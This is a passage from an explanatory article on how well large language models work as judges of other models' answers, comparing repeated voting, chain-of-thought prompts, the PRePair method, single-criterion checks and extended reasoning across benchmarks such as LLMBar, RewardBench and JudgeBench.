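Repeated voting reduces the variation in verdicts between calls with the same prompt. Adding votes makes the judge's more common verdict increasingly likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If a judge returns the right verdict on a requirement with probability p and the calls are independent, a majority of three votes is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A judge that is right 80% of the time on a case is therefore right 89.6% of the time with three votes and 94.2% with five. If it is right only 40% of the time, three votes lower its accuracy to 35.2% and five lower it to 31.7%.

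Lail found the largest gain from repetition. He had each judge score every answer eight times and averaged the scores, then calculated the accuracy using only the first few scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench 2, with the generic prompt.

| Judge | 1 score per answer | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
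| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

Combining eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, and three scores were enough for 6.7 of those points. Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, because the judge reads the prompt only once. Eight combined scores from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one score from GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate.

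The gain also depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. At the usual setting of 1.0, eight scores added 9.8 points. At 0, where many users expect identical replies every time, they still added 4.6 points, so the replies did vary.

### Ties

Much of that gain may come from breaking ties, since Lail counted a tie for first place as an error. GPT-5.4 produced ties on 353 questions (about 20%) with one score per answer and on 77 (about 4%) with eight.

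With one score, GPT-5.4 got about 489 questions wrong. If all 353 ties were for first place, they account for nearly three quarters of those errors, and GPT-5.4 clearly preferred a wrong answer on only about 136 questions. With eight scores, it did so on about 243. Repetition removed 276 ties but added only about 170 correct verdicts, so many former ties became clear wrong choices.

A user who has to pick one answer could break ties at random without calling the judge again. If every tie were between the right answer and one other, this would raise accuracy to about 81.9% with one score and about 83.7% with eight, so repetition would add under 2 points instead of 9.8. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, because some ties involve three or four answers, or only wrong ones. Lail does not report how many.

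The pattern of gains fits this explanation. The second score alone added 5.6 points, more than half of the total gain. The average of two whole-number scores can fall halfway between whole numbers, which is enough to separate many answers that had tied. The smaller gain at temperature 0 also fits, since repeated scores that rarely differ break fewer ties.

### Voting without ties

Ties can't inflate the gain when a judge returns one of two verdicts and the number of votes is odd. Peng and colleagues tested this case on a fifth of RuVerBench with six judges at temperature 1.

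On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points of balanced accuracy, however many votes were combined. The table shows the change on coding records, in points relative to a single vote.

| Votes | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5 27B | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | +4.3 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
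| 7 | +4.5 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came within three to five votes, the range Peng and colleagues recommend starting with. The exact numbers are uncertain because the sample is small. It contains a fifth of the coding checks, or about 169. If it has the same balance of labels as the whole set, only about 29 of those are labeled "not met", an average of about seven in each of four categories. One changed verdict in a group of seven moves the published score by about 1.8 points.

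GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got worse with more votes. Peng and colleagues explain this by splitting the criteria according to how often the model was right across nine runs. On 80.2% of the criteria, it was right more often than not, and voting soon made it almost always right. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, three votes 6.5% and seven votes 2.4%. Nine votes were never right on this group because it contains only criteria that most of the nine runs got wrong. After a few votes, accuracy had little room left to rise on the first group but was still falling on the second.

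Liu and colleagues tested voting in the comparison format, where the judge must choose one of two answers. Each of 25 models wrote nine explanations, each with a verdict, and the majority verdict counted. They also took a vote across five strategies: chain of thought, metrics, a reference, metrics with a reference, and swap and synthesize. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by alpha.

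| Strategy | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | All four | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 46.0 |
| Chain of thought, one verdict | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| Chain of thought, nine votes | 74.9 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 45.2 |
| Swap and synthesize | 75.6 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 86.5 |
| One vote from each of five strategies | 76.3 | 55.9 | 70.9 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
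| Debate between roles, one round | 68.0 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 30.6 |

Combining nine votes made up for the loss from chain of thought, but did no better than one verdict from the plain prompt. The verdicts still depended on order almost as much as before, with alpha rising only from 41.7 to 45.2. A judge that leans towards the first answer will usually do so in most of its nine votes, and only changing the order can reveal that.

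The vote across five strategies did better, with 67.3%. Different prompts probably lead a judge to make somewhat different mistakes, which a majority can outvote, while nine copies of one prompt lead to mostly the same mistakes. But one of the five strategies, metrics with a reference, reached 67.6% by itself in three calls, so the vote may only be averaging good strategies with weaker ones.

Debate is another way to combine verdicts. Several copies of the judge take on different roles, and each reads what the others have said before giving its view. Average accuracy fell to 62.4%, and a second round of debate did not help. GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs was 78.9% with debate and 80.8% with the rules alone, and its agreement fell from 91.0% to 83.0%. One likely reason is that voting works by cancelling independent errors, and the copies' errors are no longer independent when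 they influence one another.

### Errors that every vote repeats

Swapping cannot correct an error that the judge makes in both orders, and voting cannot correct one that it makes in most of its calls. A preference for more polished answers causes both kinds of error, because an answer's polish doesn't depend on its position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for longer, more elaborate answers in the cheap ones and none in the strongest. Such a judge may choose the four-step password answer in both orders and in all nine votes.

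Disagreement between votes is therefore a weak sign that a verdict is wrong. Lail found a correlation of only −0.13 between the spread of GPT-5.4's scores and whether its verdict was right. He tried using the spread to decide which answers needed more scores from the full model, but this did worse than asking GPT-5.4 mini eight times, which was also cheaper.

Combining verdicts from different base models may help more. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on RuVerBench. On average, the errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, so a majority vote of the three could correct many mistakes that one model repeats, though they did not test this. Lail combined GPT-5.4 with its mini version, weighting their scores by how much they varied, and reached 80.2% on held-out questions, no better than GPT-5.4 alone.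 Models from one family may share too many errors for this to help.

A user who already collects several verdicts on a pair should split them evenly between the two orders, which costs little more than using one order throughout. Three votes in each order are a reasonable start, because the gains from adding votes level off early. If the result is three to three, the user can record a tie or have a person decide.

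## Reasoning written before the verdict

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict, instead of answering only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". Because a language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, the reasoning can change the verdict. The technique helps models solve problems that take several steps, and many people expected it to help judges too. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, says that in most cases giving an explanation makes the verdict more accurate and closer to human judgment.

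In tests of whether LLM judges follow a criterion, reasoning before the verdict has usually hurt or made no difference when the judge compares two answers in one call. It has helped when the judge analyzes each answer separately or checks one requirement.

### Chain of thought on LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues kept the three rules in the prompt and changed only the required output. The judge had to explain its evaluation briefly, without naming a winner at the beginning, and then end with "Therefore, Output (a) is better" or the same sentence for the other answer.

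For the password question, a judge might write that the four-step answer is clearer and more thorough and adds useful advice, and then choose it. Those remarks are all true, but none concerns the one-sentence limit.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The last row, calculated from the group scores, weights every adversarial pair equally.

| Group of pairs | Pairs | Bare prompt | With rules | Rules and chain of thought |
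|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Answer to a neighbouring instruction | 134 | 64.2 | 78.7 | 75.0 |
| Answer to a look-alike written by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| Unhelpful answer written by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Handmade | 46 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 73.9 |
| Mean of the four adversarial groups | 319 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| All adversarial pairs weighted equally | 319 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 77.1 |

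Chain of thought lowered GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial cases from 80.8% to 76.6%. GPT-4 gave 25 fewer correct verdicts out of 638, and its accuracy fell in all four groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned more strongly towards the better-looking answer, but they give no figure for how often. The share of pairs that GPT-4 got wrong in both orders rose from 14.7% to 17.2%, which is consistent with a stronger preference for polish and accounts for 2.5 of the 4.2 lost points. The other 1.7 points came from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

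The 76.6% with rules and reasoning is 3.5 points above the bare prompt. The rules alone add 7.7 points, so adding reasoning erased more than half of that gain. Zeng and colleagues never ran chain of thought without the rules, so we can't tell from their results whether it helps a judge without other guidance. On the handmade pairs and the unhelpful answers, GPT-4 did slightly worse with rules and reasoning than with the bare prompt.

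Among the other five judges, chain of thought lowered accuracy for three, most of all for PaLM 2, which lost 10.1 points. It raised accuracy by 1.9 points for Llama 2 70B and by 2.6 for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, both of which started far below chance. ChatGPT's accuracy rose because it chose the wrong answer less consistently, and more erratic verdicts move a judge that scores 30% closer to 50%. The share of pairs it got right in both orders fell slightly, from about 11% to 10%, so the gain doesn't reflect better judgment.

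### Chain of thought across 25 models

Liu and colleagues found a small average loss from chain of thought. The table gives the mean accuracy of their 25 open models in per cent and Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of consistency. It includes three other strategies that have the judge write before its verdict.

| Strategy | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | All four | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
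| Plain prompt with rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 46.0 |
| Chain of thought | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| List of fine differences | 71.2 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 46.6 |
| Debate between roles, two rounds | 68.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| PRePair | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 55.0 |

The drop from 66.2% to 65.6% is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from the natural pairs and InstruSum. The adversarial average did not change, though it may combine opposite effects. It includes many weak models that score below chance, as ChatGPT did, and these can improve simply by becoming less consistent. The best score any model reached on the adversarial pairs was 82.8% with chain of thought and 83.1% without. On the natural pairs, the best score was 96.0% with chain of thought and 94.0% without.

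Together, the two studies show that chain of thought does not reliably improve comparisons, though the four-point drop may not occur in every case.

### Analyzing each answer separately

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in adversarial pairs before its verdict. They then read 100 explanations that had ended in a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose.

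This suggests that the judge often notices the failure but gives it too little weight. The figure is rough because the two team members who did the reading knew which answer was wrong. They also acknowledge that focusing on the bad answer's weaknesses may have made their assessment less reliable.

Their remedy is a strategy called PRePair, which takes three calls.

1. The judge receives the instruction and one answer, and writes an analysis of that answer.
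2. In a separate call, it does the same for the other answer.
3. The judge receives the instruction, both answers and both analyses, and chooses the better answer.

In one example from the paper, the instruction is "Generate an example that illustrates the concept of 'artificial intelligence'." The right answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the wrong one lists applications in transport, medicine and finance. With ordinary chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo called the list "broader and more comprehensive" and chose it. With PRePair, it wrote in its analysis of the list that the answer went beyond the instruction's request for a single example, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

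Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the separate calls matter by having the judge write the same two analyses in one call, while seeing both answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. In the "separate scores" column, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and the higher score wins. All the prompts include LLMBar's rules.

| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Chain of thought | Two analyses, one call | PRePair |
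|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

The table omits a sixth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, because the paper reports the same 61.44% for three different prompts with that model, which is probably a copying error.

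Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improves on the plain comparison by 24.48% on average, which is the mean of their six judges' relative gains. The mean gain in percentage points is about 11, and nearly all of it comes from the weaker judges. GPT-4o gained 0.3 points, or one pair.

GPT-4's gain of 3.1 points is also doubtful. Zeng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 on the same pairs and, with every pair weighted equally, measured 81.0% for the plain prompt with rules, about the same as PRePair's 80.9%. Both teams measured 77.1% for chain of thought, which is 3.9 points below Zeng and colleagues' baseline but only 0.6 below Jeong and colleagues'. Answer order may explain part of the gap between the baselines. Jeong and colleagues' accuracies all correspond to a whole number of the 319 pairs, which suggests that each judge saw each pair in only one order.

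Liu and colleagues confirm the gain for weaker judges. PRePair had the highest average accuracy of the 15 strategies they tested, and it raised average accuracy on adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 61.8%. It also made verdicts on those pairs more consistent, raising alpha from 47.3 to 59.7.

On InstruSum, PRePair lowered the average from 66.0% to 63.8%. Analysing each summary separately may hide small differences there, because each one has to meet a specific requirement about a long article, and a weak judge can easily write two equally favourable reviews. But the strongest judge, Llama 3.1 405B, rose from 79.6% with the plain prompt to 82.7% with PRePair, the best InstruSum result of any of the 375 judges.

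PRePair uses three calls to compare one pair of answers, but it needs fewer per pair when a user compares many answers, because it can reuse each analysis. Comparing ten models' answers to one question in every pairing takes 45 comparisons. PRePair adds ten analyses, for 55 calls in total, although its comparison prompts are also longer.

### Does reasoning do the harm, or comparing?

Comparing PRePair with its one-call version is the cleanest test, because the judge writes its analyses in the same format in both and the main difference is whether it can see the other answer while writing. Keeping the answers apart raised the score by 16.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.3 for Claude 3 Haiku, 9.4 for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 for GPT-4, and made no difference for GPT-4o. Reasoning therefore does little good when the judge writes it while looking at both answers, but it isn't harmful in itself, at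 least for weaker judges.

Judges that rated each answer separately beat judges that compared two answers directly by 1.9 to 16.3 points, though neither group wrote any reasoning. This is probably because a second answer gives the judge something other than the instruction to measure the first one against. For example, a one-sentence answer can look inadequate next to four numbered steps, even if it does what the user asked.

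This evidence is weaker for strong judges. In Zeng and colleagues' test, which counted ties as half right, GPT-4 did equally well in both formats when given the rules. Jeong and colleagues avoided most ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This finer score may explain part of the advantage they found for scoring GPT-4's answers separately.

On ordinary pairs, judges do better comparing two responses than scoring each one separately. Jeong and colleagues tested four judges on 358 chat pairs from the original RewardBench, where the more polished answer is usually also the better one. Plain comparison beat separate scoring for every judge, by 12.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.6 for GPT-4o. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how well judges recognize native-sounding text in 47 languages, also found that judges matched human preferences better when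 they graded two responses side by side than one at a time, by up to 18 percentage points.

No single fixed format combines all the strengths of plain comparison and separate scoring, but PRePair comes closer than either. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues found that PRePair stayed within about three points of plain comparison for every judge, while separate scoring fell behind by as much as 17.

PRePair also works alongside metrics that the judge writes for itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 53.9% on the adversarial pairs with self-generated metrics alone, 54.2% with PRePair alone and 58.3% with both. The two strategies probably scored about the same separately because both turn the judge's attention from the rival answer back to the instruction.

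### Listing differences and debating

If comparing the answers causes the problem, a prompt that makes the judge compare them more closely should lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that has the judge identify fine-grained differences between the answers and then use them to justify its choice. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, and from 53.5% to 49.5% on the adversarial pairs. The best result any model reached on those pairs was also 5.2 points lower than with the plain prompt. The likely reason is that the polished answer wins on most of the listed differences, which is also why general quality aspects failed on these pairs.

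Debate between roles also lowered average accuracy, but its effect on GPT-4 depended on the kind of pair. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.5% when the wrong answer responded to a neighbouring instruction, and fell from 77.7% to 68.1% when it was an unhelpful answer written by GPT-4. With every adversarial pair weighted equally, debate scored 81.2% and the rules alone 81.0%, so the apparent loss of 1.9 points in the published mean arises because that mean gives small groups extra weight. Debate still requires many more calls for about the same accuracy on these pairs, and it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the natural pairs by four points.

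### Checking one requirement

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps a judge decide if an answer meets a requirement when there is no rival answer to distract it. The test has 3,486 checks, each with an instruction, a model's actual answer and a criterion that people wrote or verified. Two judges assessed a sample of these checks with and without writing a rationale before the verdict, and received either one criterion per call or the whole checklist at once.

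The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50. "Reasoning" means that the judge wrote its rationale first.

| Judge | Criteria per call | All: verdict only | All: reasoning | Easy: verdict only | Easy: reasoning | Hard: verdict only | Hard: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | One | 69.0 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 51.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Whole checklist | 61.0 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 77.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
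| GPT-4.1 | One | 75.5 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 95.7 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole checklist | 63.4 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 79.8 | 50.5 | 59.0 |

Reasoning raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points over the whole sample. Pan and colleagues suggest that it makes judges base their decisions on evidence instead of intuition. This would explain the contrast with comparisons. Given a criterion such as "the answer is one sentence long", the judge knows what to look for and uses its reasoning to find evidence. When asked to pick the better answer, the judge has to decide what counts, and its reasoning can bring in qualities that shouldn't. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes the same pattern in models trained to reason at length, which judge better when a task requires explicit verification but can judge worse when reasoning widens the scope of the evaluation.

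The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, because language models produced the labels. Pan and colleagues built them in stages:

1. Four judges, GPT-4.1 among them, marked each answer's whole checklist in one call. The team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges marked the remaining criteria again, with a rationale for each verdict and without the whole-checklist format. Where all four now agreed, their verdict became the label, and the check joined the easy set.
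3. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four rationales and decided. Where the two agreed, the check joined the hard set. The team discarded the others.

On the easy set, the label is therefore GPT-4.1's own earlier verdict, reached with a rationale and without the whole-checklist format. Its 95.7% in the same setup mostly reflects its agreement with itself. Qwen2.5 32B took no part in the labelling, so its gain of 8.4 points with one criterion per call is better evidence, though the labels still come from judges that reasoned first. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85% of them, which is enough to trust the direction of a gain this large, but not its exact size.

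### One criterion or a whole checklist

Both judges did better with one criterion per call than with the whole checklist, by 7.5 and 11.7 points when they reasoned first. This gap is exaggerated because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which the four judges had disagreed in the whole-checklist format, so at least one judge was wrong in that format on every case with a correct label. One criterion per call is probably still better, since RuVerBench, which has human labels, also showed that putting several criteria in one call makes verdicts less accurate.

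The hard checks that came from system instructions (standing rules a developer gives a model) were an exception. When they reasoned first, both judges did better on these checks with the whole checklist than with one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 67.4% with the whole checklist and 63.2% with one criterion at a time. Seeing related rules together may help a judge interpret each one, but the difference may also be partly due to chance, since each group of hard checks in the sample may be small.

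*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which tests whether judges can assess explanations of why a system denied a request, offers a cleaner example of one question helping another. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, first answered several questions about each explanation in one prompt, including whether following it would get the request allowed and how good it was overall. It then answered each of these two questions alone. Its ratings of overall quality separated good explanations from bad ones less well alone (0.89) than in the joint prompt (0.94), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its answers about the outcome scored about the same either way, with 0.97 alone and 0.96 in the joint prompt.

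Answering the specific question apparently served as reasoning for the vague one. A user who needs an overall score might therefore have the judge assess the specific requirement first, in the same call. Requirements that are already specific are still safer to judge in separate calls when the budget allows.

Different judges also give more similar scores when they reason first and grade each criterion in a separate call. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 assess the same answers from a small model. When the judges marked whole checklists without reasoning, they reported that the answers met 55–80% of the requirements. With reasoning and one criterion per call, the range narrowed to 62–74%. A team that changes its judge between two tests could still mistake a 12-point difference between judges for an improvement in the model.

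### Explanation before or after the verdict

An explanation can influence a verdict only if the judge writes the explanation first. Users who want structured data can accidentally ask for the verdict first, because the judge usually fills in the fields in the order the prompt lists them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt that deliberately puts a true-or-false field before a brief justification.

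Neither LLMBar nor Liu and colleagues' study tests an explanation placed after the verdict, so the closest evidence comes from removing the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took judges that normally explained themselves first and told them to give only a verdict. It measured whether the answer a judge preferred in a comparison was also the one it scored higher when rating each answer separately. Without the explanation, many judges, including strong ones, were less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, consistency fell sharply for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, but held steady or improved slightly for a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3. The test did not measure accuracy.

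A prompt that checks one requirement should put the explanation field before the verdict field and ask only for evidence about that requirement. For the password question, the prompt could say: "Count the sentences in the answer and write the number. Then write 'met' if the number is one and 'not met' otherwise." This leaves the judge little room to mention how clear the four steps are.

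## Extended reasoning

Developers train some models to reason at length before they answer. A chain-of-thought prompt, by contrast, can get a short explanation out of any model. A model with extended reasoning can try out a verdict, check it against the instruction and drop it before writing its reply. On the password question, such a judge might start by favoring the four-step answer, reread the instruction, notice the words "in one sentence" and switch. A prompt that demands only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the reply.

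*Reasoning Is Not Free* points out that developers of open models teach extended reasoning mainly on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code, and not specifically for judging. This training may therefore improve problem solving without improving judging.

Users can often control how much a model reasons, but the settings differ between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) describes the versions available in spring 2026. Anthropic let users cap the number of thinking tokens and later moved to effort levels, OpenAI and Google offered several levels, and Together AI had an on-off switch. OpenAI's lowest level, "none", disables reasoning, while the lowest level on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, "minimal", leaves a little running. The cleanest evidence about the effect of reasoning therefore comes from tests that change the setting within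 one model.

### An early sign from o1-mini

Liu and colleagues included o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024, among the judges they ran with LLMBar's rules and no written explanation. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with GPT-4o's.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
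| o1-mini | 92.5 | 88.6 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 85.3 |

o1-mini scored highest on the adversarial pairs in this baseline test, with 26 more correct verdicts than GPT-4o out of 638. On the natural pairs it got 10 fewer right out of 200, which put its average slightly behind GPT-4o's. A judge that checks the instruction more closely would show this pattern, because closer checking helps when the polished answer is wrong but not when ordinary preference already picks the better answer. However, the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

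### Thinking on and off in the same model

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the original RewardBench. Each model has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. The team kept the prompt the same in both modes and showed every pair of responses in both orders. RewardBench's "Chat Hard" group is the most relevant to following criteria, because it consists largely of pairs from LLMBar.

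With thinking off, the team also tried adding solved examples, a rubric for each part of the benchmark, a reference answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated voting. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent. The mean is the unweighted average of the four groups, and the last column shows computation relative to the plain prompt, also averaged over the groups.

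| Setting | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Thinking off, repeated voting | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Thinking off, seven solved examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Thinking off, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Thinking off, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
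| Thinking on, plain prompt | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised mean accuracy by 10.5 points and accuracy on Chat Hard by 18.7 points. On Chat Hard, it corrected the plain judge's verdict in 22.5% of cases and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 4.0%. The judge was wrong both with and without thinking in another 17.3%.

The opposite happened on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where chain of thought lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about four points. The two tests used different models, baseline prompts and lengths of reasoning, and they don't show which difference explains the contrast. The plain prompt here contained no rules like LLMBar's, so it left more room for improvement.

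The benefit of thinking also depended on model size. On Chat Hard, thinking raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 13.5 points to 60.1%. The smallest model gained only 2.1 points and stayed below chance at 46.6%, although thinking raised its accuracy on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 83.0%.

Jayarao and colleagues compare thinking mainly with solved examples, which used far more computation and gained less than half as much. The rubric and the reference are stronger alternatives, because both used less computation than thinking. The figure for the reference presumably excludes the computation Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write it. Counting arithmetic operations can also understate the price of thinking for users who pay by the token. Thinking adds to the tokens written, which for GPT-5.4 cost $15 per million, compared with $2.50 per million tokens read, according to Lail.

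On Safety, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.6 points higher with the rubric than with thinking, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 12.8 points higher. The safety rubrics specified what a correct refusal contains, which partial refusals to penalize, and when refusing is a mistake. A model can't work out such a policy by thinking harder about the two answers. The rubric did not help the smallest model, which scored 44.0% with it.

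#### Sensitivity to bias

The same study altered 1,000 RewardBench cases in ways that should not change the verdict and measured how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model remained. The table gives its average consistency as a percentage.

| Alteration | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
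| Attribute an answer to a source such as "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Attach a demographic identity to an answer | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Lengthen the wrong answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Lengthening the wrong answer is the alteration most similar to the password failure, and it reduced the judge's consistency most, both with and without thinking. On Chat Hard, thinking raised consistency under this alteration from 59.5% to only 71.9%, so length still had a considerable effect. But thinking lowered consistency on Chat Hard from 85.7% to 83.7% when the team named a source for one answer.

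Thinking also improved accuracy outside English. On a sample from a 23-language version of RewardBench, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 75.6% to 84.5% and its Chat Hard score from 56.5% to 67.3%.

#### Larger models and harder questions

*Reasoning Is Not Free* tested Qwen 3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, again with reasoning on and off. Reasoning brought the largest gains relative to cost in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and some scores fell. The larger models made fewer errors that reasoning could correct, because they were already better judges without it.

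*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests whether judges of text and images follow varied criteria, supports the same conclusion. Models with 8 billion parameters improved clearly and consistently when they reasoned, both on open-ended tasks and on problems with verifiable steps. Larger models gained little, and reasoning may even have amplified their biases. Of the two model families tested, InternVL3.5 switches between reasoning and direct answers within the same weights, while Qwen3-VL has separately trained versions, so part of the difference between Qwen3-VL's versions may come from training.

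Because reasoning helps in some cases more than others, *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a router that decides for each case whether the judge should reason. The router learns from labeled cases to maximize accuracy while keeping average token use within a budget. Since the mix of questions may change after training, the router trains for unfavorable mixes. It gives extra weight to cases it routes badly when estimating accuracy, and to cases that use many tokens when estimating token use. The reweighted mix must stay within a set distance of the original. In the paper's experiments, this router balanced accuracy and token use better than simpler routers when the questions changed. Users without labeled cases would have to choose by category, for example by using reasoning only for calculations.

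### More effort within one model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, measured the effect of reasoning effort separately from that of the model. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, then paired a right answer with a wrong one to make 350 pairs. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, they are similar in style, so the judge has to find an error rather than look past differences in polish.

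Each judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the right answer both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The table shows the percentage scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at three effort levels.

| Effort | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
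| Medium | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| High | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

The judge made 247 correct decisions at low reasoning effort and 36 more at high effort. Twenty of those 36 came from reasoning puzzles and seven from the small coding group. This fits another result from Tan and colleagues, that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at answering the same questions. More effort probably helps the judge solve the puzzle and then recognize the wrong answer.

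GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the same test with the same prompt, but the models differ in more than reasoning. The comparison is also unfair to GPT-4o because the test uses pairs of its own answers, which are harder for a model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own.

### Rubric judges in September 2026

JudgeBench's effort results come from an old model and measure error finding. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested effort on current judges that apply stated criteria. They took 5,003 checks, each with one text and one criterion, from seven public benchmarks with human labels and grouped them into nine panels. In two panels, a criterion is either met or not met. In the other seven, most criteria have several ordered levels, such as a grade from 1 to 5.

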